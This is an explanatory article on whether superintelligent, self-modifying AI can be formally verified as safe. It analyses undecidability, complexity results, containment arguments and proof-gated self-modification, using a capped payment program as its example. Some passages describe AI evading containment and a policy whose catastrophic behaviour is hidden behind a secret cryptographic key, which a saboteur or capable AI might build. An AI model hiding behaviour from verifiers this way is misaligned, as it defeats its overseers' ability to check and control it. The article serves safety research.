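# Verifying the safety of superintelligent, self-modifying AI: why it may be infeasible, and what can be verified today

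## What it means to verify that a system is safe

Verifying that an AI system is safe means showing, by proof, testing or inspection, that it has a stated safety property under stated assumptions. The practice is older than modern AI. Chip designers routinely use mathematical proof to check circuits, and software engineers use related methods to find bugs and security holes. The task is harder for a superintelligence, a system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Developers may one day build such a system, and it might rewrite its own code, which would make verification harder still.

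Researchers disagree about whether anyone could verify that a superintelligent, self-modifying AI is safe. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues that a lasting guarantee is mathematically impossible for any truly general system that keeps modifying itself. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a survey of research priorities, says that current methods of proof cannot give strong assurance about how the most advanced systems behave, but that further work may yield practical techniques. The disagreement is partly about the facts and partly about what "verify" and "infeasible" mean.

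### The four parts of a verification claim

Formal verification is verification by mathematical proof, usually with a computer checking the steps. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) describes it as a procedure with three inputs: a model S of the system, a model E of its environment, and the property Φ that the system should have. The verifier outputs "yes" or "no" depending on whether S satisfies Φ when it runs in E. A "no" usually comes with a counterexample, which is a record of one run that violates Φ. A "yes" sometimes comes with a certificate, which is evidence, such as a proof, that a checker can examine without repeating the work of finding it.

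Any verification claim needs to identify the system, the assumptions about its environment, the specification (a precise statement of the property being verified) and the evidence, even if that evidence is not a proof. "This model is safe" identifies only the system, so nobody can check it.

The environment, E, is the easiest part to overlook. For a device driver, the software that lets a computer use a printer or a disk, E is the operating system. *Trustworthy AI* (2020) explains that engineers write E down to make the assumptions behind their verification explicit. If they get E wrong, the proof may still succeed, but it won't apply to the environment the system actually runs in. *Sciduction* (2012) lists this as one of the ways verification misses real bugs.

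Ordinary software is easier to verify in this respect because its correctness is relative to a fixed, known machine, whereas AI systems, especially robots, act in surroundings that their designers only partly know. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016) treats this as perhaps the most important difference between the two. Seshia and colleagues doubt that anyone could even list the variables that matter for a self-driving car in rush-hour traffic. The usual remedy is to model the environment loosely, so that E includes more behaviour than could really occur. For city traffic, they expect this would overwhelm engineers with reports of failures that could never happen.

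The specification can also be wrong, so engineers distinguish verification, which means checking whether the system meets its specification, from validation, which means checking whether the specification captures what people need.

### Proof, testing and inspection: a payment program

Suppose a company wants a program that never sends more than $100. The program reads the requested amount and sends it if it is $100 or less. Otherwise it sends nothing.

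A proof has two cases. If the request is for $100 or less, the program sends that amount. If the request is for more, the program sends $0. Both amounts are within the limit and no other case exists, so we can conclude without running the program that no request can lead to a payment above $100.

A tester runs the program on, say, 1,000 requests and checks what leaves the account. If the program stores amounts in cents as a 32-bit whole number, there are about 4.3 billion possible requests, and the tests cover roughly one in 4.3 million. Suppose a programmer, while looking for another bug, added a line that waives the limit when the request is for exactly $7,341.18, and forgot to remove it. A thousand random requests would almost certainly miss it. Attempting the proof would reveal the line, because it creates a third case in which the payment is over the limit.

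Inspection means looking at how the system works inside, in this case by reading the code. It covers only what the inspector reads and understands, so a stray exception that is obvious in a program of ten lines may go unnoticed in one of ten million. Inspection can show why a program behaves as it does, which test results cannot.

Agarwal (2026), in *On the Formal Limits of Alignment Verification*, uses a sorting procedure to distinguish proof from testing. Computer scientists accept such a procedure because they can prove that it puts every permissible list in order, not because it has sorted many lists correctly. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a general reason why observing behaviour falls short of proof. Observations verify a hypothesis about a system only if no rival hypothesis predicts the same observations. Unless a tester happens to try $7,341.18, the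 clean payment program and the one with the forgotten line give the same results on all 1,000 tests, so the tests cannot distinguish them.

For AI systems, the Singapore AI Safety Institute lists methods that fall under the same three headings. Testing includes "red-teaming", which means deliberately attacking a system to make it misbehave. Proof includes work on formal guarantees, for instance about the code that surrounds or contains an AI model. Inspection includes interpretability research, the study of what goes on inside a model.

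Then the owner of the company finds that the program has sent $100 forty times that day. She had meant to limit it to $100 a day, but the specification limited each payment to $100, so the program could overspend by $3,900 without violating it. The proof is still valid and the 1,000 tests still pass, as would a million more, because both methods correctly checked the program against that specification. *Sciduction* reduces the question of when verification is finished to "have we written enough properties (and the right ones)?"

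A wrong assumption about the environment can cause a similar surprise. The proof assumes that the payment network carries out each instruction once. If the network repeats an instruction after a lost connection, a request for $100 sends $200, even though the program has no error.

### Sound, complete and tractable verifiers

The two-step proof dealt with one program. The impossibility arguments concern a more ambitious kind of verifier, a procedure that takes in many different systems and gives a verdict on each. Three properties matter.

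A verifier is *sound* if it never approves a system that lacks the property. It is *complete* if it approves every system that has the property. It is *tractable* if it finishes in a reasonable time, which computer scientists usually take to mean that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the system's size. If the time grows as the cube of the size, doubling the size multiplies the time by eight, which is often manageable. If the time doubles with each added component, verification soon takes too long to be practical.

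Soundness by itself is cheap. A verifier that rejects every payment program will never approve a bad one, and it gives its answer instantly. It is also useless, because the company ends up with no program. Any two of the three properties are easy to get together:

| Verifier | Sound | Complete | Tractable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects everything | Yes | No | Yes |
| Approves everything | No | Yes | Yes |
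| Tries every possible input, where the inputs are finite in number and every run ends | Yes | Yes | No: each extra bit of input doubles the work |

In *Soundness and Completeness*, the computer scientist Bertrand Meyer gives the example of a bank that prevents all card fraud by declining every payment. When engineers must compromise, Meyer thinks they should usually give up some completeness, since a false alarm does less harm than a missed error. But they should give up only some, because programmers stop using a tool that produces too many false alarms. Developers would presumably also stop using a safety check that rejected most good AI systems.

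Writers use these terms differently. Meyer points out that their meanings depend on which mistake one is trying to avoid. Suppose a tool wrongly reports that a piece of code can never run. If the tool only advises programmers on style, this is a false alarm, which is a failure of completeness. But if the tool automatically deletes such code, the same mistake removes something the program needs and is a failure of soundness. In AI safety, the mistake to avoid is approving an unsafe system, and the definitions above are based on that.

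Agarwal argues that no verifier of alignment (roughly, whether an AI system pursues the goals its makers intended) can be at once sound, tractable and "general", meaning complete and valid for every possible input. Agarwal uses a learned score that stands in for human approval as an example of a verifier that is general and tractable but not sound. The example does not quite fit the definition, because a good system can receive a low score, which would make the verifier incomplete. A verifier that approves every system would be a clearer example. Whether the impossibility holds depends on Agarwal's premises, including that the verifier must cover an unlimited range of inputs.

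### Neural networks and their weights

The payment program was easy to verify partly because a person wrote it and put the limit on its own line of code. Most current AI systems have no line of code that states a limit like this.

A neural network is a long calculation built from many small, similar steps. Each unit in the network multiplies each of its inputs by a *weight*, adds up the results and applies a simple rule, such as replacing a negative total with zero. It then passes the answer to other units. With inputs 2 and 3 and weights 0.5 and −1, the total is 1 − 3 = −2, so the unit passes on 0. Large language models, the networks behind chatbots, have billions of weights or more. The weights capture what the model has learned, according to *Beyond the binary* from the Centre for Future Generations.

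A training program sets these numbers. It starts from more or less random weights and adjusts them repeatedly so that the network makes fewer errors on some task, such as predicting the next word of a text. Developers write the training program and the code that does the arithmetic, but not the behaviour, and they often learn what a model can do only by trying it out. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) say this separates AI from aviation and nuclear engineering, where engineers design to a precise specification and can base a safety argument on it.

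So a company that lets a neural network decide on payments cannot look up the $100 limit. It can read every weight, and in that sense it knows its system exactly, but the weights are little help to an inspector.

A learned component also makes the specification harder to write. Seshia and colleagues ask what the specification would be for the component of a self-driving car that tells humans from other objects. Nobody knows how to define mathematically which patterns of pixels are a person. They advise specifying the whole car instead, by requiring it to keep a minimum distance from every object while it moves. That requirement is easy to state and does not mention the learned component. The payment company could similarly put the old comparison, in ordinary code, between the network and the bank. It would then have a proof of the $100 limit whatever the network did, but no assurance that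 the payments under $100 were sensible.

### The hard case and the three senses of "infeasible"

Superintelligence and self-modification each add a separate difficulty to verifying that an AI is safe. A very simple program can rewrite itself, and a network whose weights never change could still be more intelligent than its developers.

A system modifies itself when it changes its own code or weights, or builds its own successor. If the payment program rewrites itself, the proof about it still holds for the old code but doesn't cover the new code. Gumbau Mezquita therefore separates two questions: whether a fixed system has a property now, and whether anyone can tell, before a change, that the property will survive it. Systems that learn while in use already raise a mild form of this problem. Seshia and colleagues observe that engineers must either account for such a system's future changes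 in advance or verify it again as it changes.

When a system's reasoning is beyond human understanding, the other parts of a verification claim become harder to establish. Inspectors may be unable to follow what they see. Specification writers have to rule out harms caused by means they have not thought of. The people who model the environment have to guess what a cleverer agent could do to it, including to the modelers themselves.

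When somebody calls verification infeasible in such a case, they may mean any of three things.

**No general method can exist.** Some yes-or-no questions are *undecidable*, meaning that no algorithm answers them correctly in every case. One such question is whether an arbitrary program will ever send more than $100. No single method can answer it for all programs, but it can still be settled for particular ones, as the two-step argument did for the program above. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, relies on results of this kind and states that they do not make every restricted system hard to verify.

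**A method exists but needs too much computation.** Gumbau Mezquita gives the example of chess. The game is finite, with around 10^44 positions, so in principle a computer could work backwards from the final positions and find the right reply to every move. At a billion positions a second, just visiting them all would take about 3 × 10^27 years.

**Nobody can state what should be proved.** The rule "never send more than $100" is precise enough to check, but nobody has yet defined "never make a payment that the owner would regret" precisely enough to prove that a system obeys it. A faster computer would not help with this. Großmann argues that alignment as a whole has the same problem, because human values differ between people, conflict with one another and change over time, and AI systems may themselves change them. Agarwal similarly objects that "99% aligned" has no meaning until somebody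 defines full alignment.

Each obstacle calls for a different response. Engineers can get around undecidability by restricting the kinds of system they build or by accepting a verifier that rejects some good ones. When a check takes too much computation, a better algorithm or a smaller system may make it practical later. When the specification is missing, people have to decide what they want or fall back on a narrower property that they can state. Gumbau Mezquita calls both undecidability and excessive computation "unverifiability", because either is enough to stop a verifier from being sound, complete and tractable. That is a fair use of the word, but it obscures a practical difference, since better engineering can reduce the computation a check needs, though it cannot make an undecidable question decidable.

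## What undecidability rules out, and what it leaves open

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether that program will eventually stop. Most arguments that nobody could verify a superintelligent AI start from this theorem or a closely related one. These arguments also depend on premises about AI, and most of the disagreement is about those premises.

### The halting problem

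A program *halts* on an input if it finishes after some number of steps. Running the program can show that it halts, but not that it never will. If it has run for a million steps without halting, it may halt at the next one or never.

Suppose we had a perfect checker, Halts(P, x), which always correctly returns "yes" or "no" for whether program P halts on input x. A program is text, so it can also be an input. We could then write a program called Contrary, which takes a program P and runs Halts(P, P) to check whether P halts when given its own text. Contrary loops forever if the result is "yes" and stops if it is "no".

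If Contrary halts when run on its own text, Halts must have returned "no". If it never halts, Halts must have returned "yes". Halts is wrong in both cases, however it works, so no perfect checker can exist.

The theorem rules out a single method that works for every program, but people can still settle particular cases, sometimes with great effort. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) discusses "busy beavers", very small programs that write as many symbols as possible and then halt. At the time, there were about 40 programs with five internal states that experts believed would never halt, though nobody could prove it. In 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, completed the proofs for five states and checked them by computer.

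### From halting to harm

The same obstacle applies to the $100 payment limit. For any program M and input x, we can write a payment program that ignores the request, runs M on x and, if that run ends, sends $7,341.18. Running M moves no money by itself, so the payment program breaks the limit exactly when M halts on x. A perfect checker for the limit could therefore be used to decide whether any program halts on any input, which no program can do.

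Alfonseca and colleagues use this kind of argument, called a reduction, to show that harm is undecidable. Their program, HaltHarm, runs an arbitrary machine T on an input I and then calls a routine that harms people, so it does harm if and only if T halts on I.

Henry Gordon Rice showed in 1953 that the trick works for every semantic property that some programs have and others lack. A semantic property concerns what a program does, as opposed to how its code is written. Gumbau Mezquita reproduces the standard proof. Suppose a program that never returns anything lacks the property, and choose a program q that has it. Now build a program that runs M on x, throws away the result, and then does what q does. If M halts, the new program behaves exactly like q and has the property. If M doesn't halt, the new program never returns anything and lacks the property. So anyone who could always tell whether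 a program has the property could solve the halting problem. If a program that never returns anything has the property instead, the same proof works with a q that lacks it.

Rice's theorem does not cover facts about the code itself. An algorithm can check whether a program contains a loop or has more than 100 states. Engineers can therefore require code to be written in a way that guarantees the behaviour they want. The payment company might accept only programs in which every payment passes through one line that compares the amount with $100. A checker can confirm that a program has this structure. It will reject some programs that keep to the limit in another way, which the company may find acceptable.

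### All programs, or the one in front of you

Alfonseca and colleagues, whose paper appeared in a journal in 2021, go on from harm to the containment of a superintelligence. They generously assume that somebody has already stated precisely what counts as harm. The rest of the argument runs as follows:

1. To contain a superintelligence is to stop it from acting whenever its program R, given the state of the world D, would harm people, and to let it act otherwise.
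2. Containing it therefore requires an algorithm that decides whether R will do harm given D.
3. A superintelligence can simulate any program, its input can be anything, and it has at least one operation that harms people.
4. No algorithm decides harm for all such programs and inputs.
5. So nobody can contain a superintelligence.

The usual reply is that the theorem rules out a method that works for every program, whereas a developer needs to verify only one. *On Controllability of AI* (2020), though pessimistic about confining AI, notes that the proof works "only for arbitrary programs".

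That reply is incomplete, because HaltHarm is a single program and only its input varies. Even for one program whose code we know completely, there may be no algorithm that correctly determines whether each input will lead to harm. An operator who planned to vet every input before passing it to a superintelligence would face this problem.

Verifying a system, however, usually means checking whether any input makes it do harm. HaltHarm does harm when given a machine that halts, so a verifier can reject it without solving the halting problem.

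A program that can simulate any other program can also be proved to stay within a safety limit. Imagine a payment program that accepts any program as its request, runs it and reads the result as an amount of money. It sends the amount if it is $100 or less, and otherwise sends nothing. This payment program is *Turing-complete*, meaning it can carry out any computation that any computer can. No algorithm can predict, for every request, what it will pay or whether it will pay at all. But we can prove that it keeps to the limit by checking three cases: the computation never ends and no money is sent, it ends with an amount within the limit, or it ends with an amount over the limit and no money is sent.

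Rice's theorem shows only that no algorithm can sort all programs into those that keep to the payment limit and those that break it. Gumbau Mezquita infers from the theorem that evaluating any non-trivial alignment property of a Turing-complete AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that matches people across most tasks) is undecidable. If this means that nobody can verify such a property for a particular Turing-complete system, the capped payment program is a counterexample.

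Undecidability doesn't prevent us from verifying the capped program because it has no way to send more than $100, whatever it computes. In terms of the containment argument, it lacks the harmful operation. Alfonseca and colleagues expect that such restrictions would make a superintelligence useless. They argue that a system meant to help with epidemics, poverty or climate change will need a general programming language, powerful sensors and the state of the world as its input, and that formal verification works only for highly restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains. They may be right, but this is a judgement about engineering and doesn't follow from the theorem. The cap shows that we can restrict what a system does without restricting what it computes. It works because a computer can compare an amount with $100 at the moment of payment. Nobody has a similar test for "harms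 people", so the lack of a specification may be a greater obstacle to ruling out harm than undecidability is.

Alfonseca and colleagues also concede that people already live comfortably with undecidability. Nobody has proved that opening a phone app won't set off a chain of events that launches missiles, and we open apps anyway. They doubt that we could reasonably be as confident about a superintelligence.

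### Rejecting what nobody can prove

That argument defines containment as stopping every harmful action and allowing every harmless one. In verification terms, this requires both soundness and completeness. The theorem doesn't rule out a container that stops every harmful action but may also block some harmless ones.

The same goes for verifiers. One simple design approves a system only if the developer supplies a proof of its safety that passes a line-by-line check. A proof is finite, so the check always ends. If the developer can't find a proof, the verifier rejects the system. If the rules of proof are reliable and the specification is right, it never approves an unsafe system.

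Some safe systems will go unverified because of Kurt Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, published in 1931. The theorem states that any consistent formal system (a set of axioms and rules from which a machine could generate proofs) that includes basic arithmetic has at least one sentence in its language that can be neither proved nor disproved within the system.

A result of this kind follows from the halting problem. If a formal system proved only true statements and contained, for every program that never halts, a proof that it never halts, we could decide whether any program M halts. We would run M while generating every possible proof in order of length, and eventually either M would halt or a proof that it never halts would appear. Since no algorithm can decide this for every M, there must be some program that never halts but that the formal system cannot prove never halts. If we add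 a payment of $7,341.18 to the end of that program, it will never reach the payment and so never break the $100 limit, but no proof in that formal system can show this.

Gumbau Mezquita argues that a formal system adequate for reasoning about an AGI must include arithmetic, so by Gödel's theorem some true statements about the AGI's safety will have no proof in it. A verifier that relies on that formal system must therefore either leave some safe systems uncertified or issue false certificates. The argument is correct, and engineers would choose the former.

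How much these theorems matter in practice depends on which safe programs have no proof of safety. No company would want the payment program that lacks one, since it consists of a pointless computation followed by an instruction to make an illegal payment, which it never reaches. The theorems are compatible with every program that anyone would want to run having a proof, and also with no system of superhuman ability having one. They don't settle which is closer to the truth, so the case for pessimism has to rest on something else, such as how developers build AI systems or how hard it is to define "safe".

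### When the checker is itself in doubt

A developer might hope to hand the work of verification to a very capable AI. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, prove that such a system must fall short somewhere. They define their terms strictly:

- A system is *safe* if it never makes a false claim. It may answer "don't know".
- A system is *trusted* if people assume that it is safe.
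- A system is an *AGI* if, whenever a human has a provably correct solution to a problem, the system can also solve it with some probability above zero.

They show that no system can be all three. In the simplest version, A is an AI that judges whether programs halt, always finishes, and gives the same answer each time. A program G runs A on G's own text, then loops forever if A answers "halts" and stops if A answers anything else. A safe A cannot answer "halts", because G would then loop and the answer would be false. So A gives some other answer, and G stops. Anyone who assumes that A is safe can use this reasoning to prove that G halts, but A can never give that answer. A human can therefore solve a problem that A cannot, so A is not an AGI.

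The word "safe" is misleading here, because the definition concerns only what A claims. An AI could do terrible things without ever making a mistake about programs, or make such mistakes and be harmless. Panigrahy and Sharan's 2026 version for the FORC conference, *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, replaces "safe" with "accurate" and "AGI" with "human-level reasoning". It also extends the proof to an AI that judges whether programs ever enter a pre-defined harmful state, provided that the AI always finishes and never enters such a state itself.

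The theorem limits what an AI can do as a verifier, but it doesn't settle whether people can verify the AI's own conduct. A sound AI verifier will be incomplete, and the programs it fails to verify include some that people who trust the verifier can easily prove harmless.

The human's advantage is also smaller than it seems. The human's proof that G halts assumes that A is accurate, and A could write out the same proof from the same assumption. The definitions count this proof as a solution for the human but require A to output a verdict. Panigrahy and Sharan don't claim that human reasoning is better in general, and they distinguish their theorem from John Lucas and Roger Penrose's much-disputed argument that Gödel's theorem shows no machine can match the human mind.

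Retraining A to get G right doesn't remove the problem, because the retrained system has its own version of G. An AI verifier that replied "don't know" about its own G, and was otherwise accurate and well informed, would still be extremely useful. Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that their result is about the worst case and that such a system might solve a vast number of interesting problems. But they suggest that programs that call the AI judging them may become less unusual as AI systems take on more general work.

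Yampolskiy (2016), in *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability*, reaches a broader conclusion without relying on undecidability. He argues that a proof deserves only as much confidence as its checker. That checker may contain errors, so it needs its own checker, and so on without end. In practice the chain usually stops at a human, whose brain nobody can verify, so no proof gives complete certainty. An AI can also serve as a checker, so the same uncertainty applies to AI. He considers his own argument unverifiable but probably correct.

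This is hard to dispute as a point about certainty, but it applies equally to the proof that the capped payment program keeps to its limit, and to all of mathematics. Yampolskiy accepts that we can reduce the remaining doubt by spending more on checking, and writes that probabilistic methods should provide "as much assurance as we are willing to pay for".

Six years later, Yampolskiy (2022), in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, accepted that people can verify a fixed program for playing tic-tac-toe from its source code, and called it safe "in every sense". The regress of verifiers applies to that program too, so it cannot be what sets superintelligence apart. His later argument depends mainly on the claim that, where human extinction is possible, "there is no such thing as partial safety". That claim is about how much assurance is enough. Someone who thought a one-in-a-trillion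 chance of error was acceptable could accept the whole regress argument and still want the proof.

Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, survey the literature and find that some of the impossibility theorems are too specific or rest on unstated assumptions that limit where they apply. They list unverifiability and uncontainability as proved, but describe the proof that AI is uncontrollable as holding "under degenerate conditions". They conclude that impossibility results based on deduction rule out 100% guarantees of security. A guarantee of less than 100% can still be useful.

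### Systems built to be checked

If no algorithm can judge every AI, developers could limit themselves to building the kinds that an algorithm can judge, as Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) propose in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*. Developers would start from a small set of components proven to have the desired property and combine them only in ways that preserve it. This yields an infinite family of systems that all have the property by construction.

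They also want every system to halt within a limited number of steps. Many neural networks already do, because data passes through them once, from input to output, and the amount of arithmetic is fixed in advance. If the input is L bits long and we have a *judge*, a function that labels each pair of input and output acceptable or unacceptable, we could verify such a network by running it on all 2^L inputs. That takes about a million runs for 20 bits, but about 2 × 10^90 for 300 bits, which is far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

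Their easier suggestion is to leave the network unverified and run the judge on each output as it appears. If the judge rejects an output, the system replaces it with a default that the judge accepts. The $100 cap is a filter of this kind, and the proof that it works is equally short.

Guaranteeing that a program halts is not enough to make its other properties decidable, although Melo and colleagues write that it is. Consider a payment program that takes in a whole number n, runs some program M for n steps, and then sends $101 if M has halted and nothing otherwise. This payment program always halts. But it keeps to the $100 limit for every n only if M never halts, so no algorithm can decide for every M whether the payment program keeps to the limit. To make the question decidable, engineers must also limit the size of the input, as Melo and colleagues do in their example with L bits.

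They acknowledge that defining the judge is the main practical difficulty, and that a system that always halts may still be misaligned. The guarantee can also be lost when a verified language model is put in a loop to make it an agent that acts repeatedly. The judge approved single outputs, and a series of acceptable outputs may be unacceptable as a whole, as when the payment company's program sent $100 forty times. To stop the loop from running forever, they suggest a counter that forces the agent into a final state. They would limit the final states to around 32, so that human specialists could examine each one.

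Gumbau Mezquita replies that finite, halting systems only move the problem elsewhere, and bases this on a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950. A *finite structure* is a finite collection of objects with relations between them, such as a group of computers and the cables that connect them. The sentence "Every computer has a cable to some other computer" is true in some of these structures and false in others. Trakhtenbrot showed that no algorithm can decide, for every such sentence, whether it is true in all finite structures.

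The proof again uses halting. For any program M, one can write a sentence that describes a complete log of a run of M. The objects are moments in time and memory cells, and the relations record what each cell contains at each moment. The sentence requires each moment to follow from the one before by M's rules, and requires M to halt at some moment. Because a halting run has a finite log, and only a halting run can fit the description, the claim "no finite structure fits" is true exactly when M runs forever.

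Gumbau Mezquita treats finite structures as possible arrangements of hardware and concludes that no algorithm can certify safety across all of them. But any given machine is one finite structure, and he accepts that exhaustive search can in principle settle whether one fixed structure is safe. Exhaustive search can also in principle cover all machines up to some fixed size, since there are only finitely many. He wants a guarantee that covers every structure because a self-modifying system might turn itself into any of them, a concern that applies only to systems that change.

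Trakhtenbrot's theorem also doesn't establish the conclusion because it only rules out a method that works for every sentence. A particular sentence can still have a proof that covers every finite structure at once. For example, the proof about the capped payment program doesn't depend on how much memory the computer has, so it holds for both a pocket calculator and a data centre.

### Decidable, but at what cost?

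For a fixed, finite system, the question is usually how long verification takes. Panigrahy and Sharan show that self-reference still limits what an AI can verify when there is a time limit. A program can use an AI, A, to judge whether the program itself will halt within T steps, and then halt at once if A answers "no". A quick "no" would therefore be false. However large T is, an accurate A must either run for almost T steps or answer "don't know". Yet a person who trusts A can prove in a few lines that the program won't halt within T steps.

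Other results need no self-reference. *The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) starts from logical formulas, which combine yes-or-no variables with "and", "or" and "not". A formula is a *tautology* if it is true for every setting of its variables. Given any formula, Yao constructs an AI policy that takes a setting of the variables as its input, acts harmlessly if that setting makes the formula true, and acts harmfully otherwise. The policy is safe on every input exactly when the formula is a tautology.

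This makes verification *coNP-complete*. A single bad input proves that a policy is unsafe, and anyone can check it quickly. Proving that a policy is safe seems much harder. A fast method that worked for every policy would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems, and computer scientists have searched for those without success.

According to Großmann, Agarwal establishes a similar result for feed-forward networks, in which data passes through once. Deciding whether such a network has a non-trivial alignment property over all its inputs is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large class of search problems for which nobody knows a fast general method. For Turing-complete systems the question is undecidable, as expected from Rice's theorem. Researchers have also proved that verifying particular kinds of network is computationally hard, including transformers, which chatbots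 use.

Gumbau Mezquita claims a stronger result. He argues that checking alignment for a single finite structure is *PSPACE-hard* in the worst case, meaning it is at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time. His argument assumes that alignment specifications need a particular, very expressive logic. He asserts this without proving it, and the $100 limit doesn't need such a logic. He also states that no method faster than exponential exists if P ≠ PSPACE, the standard assumption that some problems solvable with moderate memory have no polynomial-time solution. That doesn't follow, because the assumption allows methods whose running time grows faster than any fixed power of the size but more slowly than an exponential.

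Yao says that allowing a small error rate would not solve the problem, because verification remains coNP-complete for any tolerance below the smallest error rate that an imperfect policy could have. But a tolerance that low permits no errors at all. If a policy has m yes-or-no inputs and all combinations are equally likely, the smallest possible error rate above zero is one in 2^m. Yao also claims that the standard society will demand of powerful AI, about one failure in a billion, lies within the hard region for any sufficiently complex system. However, adding inputs lowers the threshold, which moves that standard out of the hard region. The threshold is about one in a billion with 30 inputs, but about one in 10^30 with 100 inputs, so the proof no longer covers a standard of one in a billion.

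These hardness results all concern the *worst case*, which can mean either the worst input a system might meet or the worst system a verifier might receive. Yao defends worst-case analysis on the grounds that capable AI systems seek out edge cases and that a single failure could be catastrophic. Those are good reasons to demand safety on every input rather than on average. But hardness theorems concern the systems that are hardest to verify, and Yao's reasons don't show that a developer's particular system is among them.

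A formula with 300 variables has about 2 × 10^90 possible settings. If it begins "A or not A or", it is a tautology whatever follows, and a reader can see this without trying any settings. Another formula of the same length might be too hard for every computer on Earth to check. Because verification is coNP-complete, no known method is fast on all formulas, but this result doesn't give an estimate of how long a particular formula will take.

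A system is more likely to be a hard case if someone deliberately made it one. Yao describes a policy whose catastrophic behaviour depends on a secret cryptographic key, so that finding the behaviour is as hard as breaking the cryptography. A human saboteur could build such a policy, and perhaps a sufficiently capable AI could too. A verifier that approves only systems proven safe would reject it, since nobody could prove it safe. This protects a developer who can insist on a proof from the start. It helps less when the developer has already trained a large network and has no proof either way, because the verifier would reject that network whether or not it contained hidden behaviour of this kind.

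## What happens to a guarantee when the system changes itself

The verifiers discussed so far check programs that don't change. A system that rewrites itself needs a guarantee that also covers its future versions. No algorithm can provide such a guarantee for every possible change, but a developer who restricts which changes are allowed can keep a guarantee through any number of them, though doing so has drawbacks.

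### Self-modification as an operator

Gumbau Mezquita describes self-modification with a *transition operator*, Φ, a function that takes the text of a program and returns the text of its next version. He requires only that an algorithm can compute Φ and that it always returns something. From a first version x₀, the system moves to x₁ = Φ(x₀), then to x₂ = Φ(x₁), and so on. Each version is an ordinary program with fixed code, and only which version is running changes. A nightly software update and a training run that turns one set of weights into another both fit this description.

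Gumbau Mezquita's theorem is about whether Φ changes a program's safety, so that the program is safe and its next version is unsafe, or the reverse. Suppose that what the next version does depends only on what the current one does, and not on how its code is written. Whether Φ changes a program's safety is then a semantic property, and Rice's theorem applies as long as Φ changes the safety of some programs but not others. To ensure that, he assumes that a program that never returns anything is unsafe and remains so after the change, and that Φ makes at least one safe program unsafe. Therefore, no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether Φ will change its safety.

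He infers that no algorithm can take a program already known to be safe and decide whether its next version will be safe, but his own example shows that this doesn't follow. In the example, a program is safe if it answers every input, and Φ turns any program into one that can answer only the input 0. The next version is therefore always unsafe, so for a program known to be safe, an algorithm can always answer "no". The question is undecidable in this example only because no algorithm can always tell whether the current version is safe.

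The inference does hold for other operators. Suppose each program in a family of payment programs stores the text of some program M and an input x, and never sends any money. Let Φ read the stored text and return a new program that runs M on x and then sends $7,341.18. Φ always finishes, because it writes the new program without running it. Every program in the family keeps to the $100 limit, but its next version breaks the limit exactly when M halts on x. An algorithm that could decide which of these programs stay safe after Φ changes them would solve the halting problem.

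So no method works for arbitrary operators, though, as with Rice's theorem, a particular operator may still be easy to handle. For example, an operator might replace the code that calculates the payment amount with anything at all, but never change the line that compares the amount with $100. The program could behave differently every day forever, and every version would keep to the limit. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that lasting certification is available only for a system that has stopped changing what it computes, which he equates with narrow AI, but this program could be certified while it keeps changing. When he discusses engineering, he allows that his theorem may no longer apply if developers restrict Φ to a small set of permitted changes, though the system then gives up some capacity to improve itself.

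### A proof for every change

Developers can restrict the operator without listing the permitted changes in advance by using a *modification gate*, a check that accepts or rejects each proposed change. Suppose the payment company has proved that version 0 of its program keeps to the limit. Suppose also that the gate installs a new version only if it comes with a proof that it keeps to the limit too. Version 0 keeps to the limit, and whenever one version does, so does the next. By mathematical induction, every version does, however many changes are made.

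The induction fails unless the property also covers the gate. Version 5 might keep to the limit but install version 6 without checking it. Each proof therefore has to show that the new version both keeps to the limit and changes itself only through the gate.

None of this contradicts the undecidability theorem, because the gate can reject a change when nobody has found a proof either way. Gumbau Mezquita objects that a chain of certificates, one for each stage, never adds up to a certificate that safety will persist. That is right if each certificate arrives after the change, but if the proof has to come first, the chain covers every version that runs. The system may never find another change it can prove safe, however, in which case the guarantee would still hold but the system would stop improving.

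Waiting for proofs also slows the system down. If a new version starts work before the verifier has finished, it runs uncertified until then. The old version can keep running in the meantime, but then the system can't adapt faster than its new versions can be verified. The system also loses every good change that has no proof, or whose proof is too long to find.

The specification has to stay fixed too. Gumbau Mezquita defends this requirement because any system would meet a standard that changed along with it. But a fixed specification also preserves mistakes. If the company's specification allows $100 per payment when the owner meant $100 a day, the error would still be there after a million versions. The assumptions about the environment also have to remain true, and an improved system may make them false. A faster payment program might overload the network, which could start to lose connections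 and repeat instructions.

If the gate stays fixed forever, the system can never improve its own standards of proof. But before the system can replace the gate, somebody has to prove that the new one is trustworthy, which Löb's theorem makes difficult.

### Proof-carrying code

In 1996 the computer scientists George Necula and Peter Lee introduced *proof-carrying code*, which applies the same idea to ordinary software. They wanted an operating system to be able to run a stranger's code, such as a filter that picks out certain network messages, at full speed and without risk to the rest of the machine.

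The operating system publishes a safety policy, for instance that the filter may read only the message it is given and write only to its own small area of memory. The supplier sends the code with a proof that the code obeys the policy. The operating system uses the code to determine what the proof must establish, then checks the proof line by line. If the check succeeds, the code runs without further monitoring.

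The supplier does the hard work of finding the proof, and the operating system can check it quickly without trusting the supplier. If someone alters the code on the way, the operating system rejects it unless the proof still holds, in which case the altered code is also safe.

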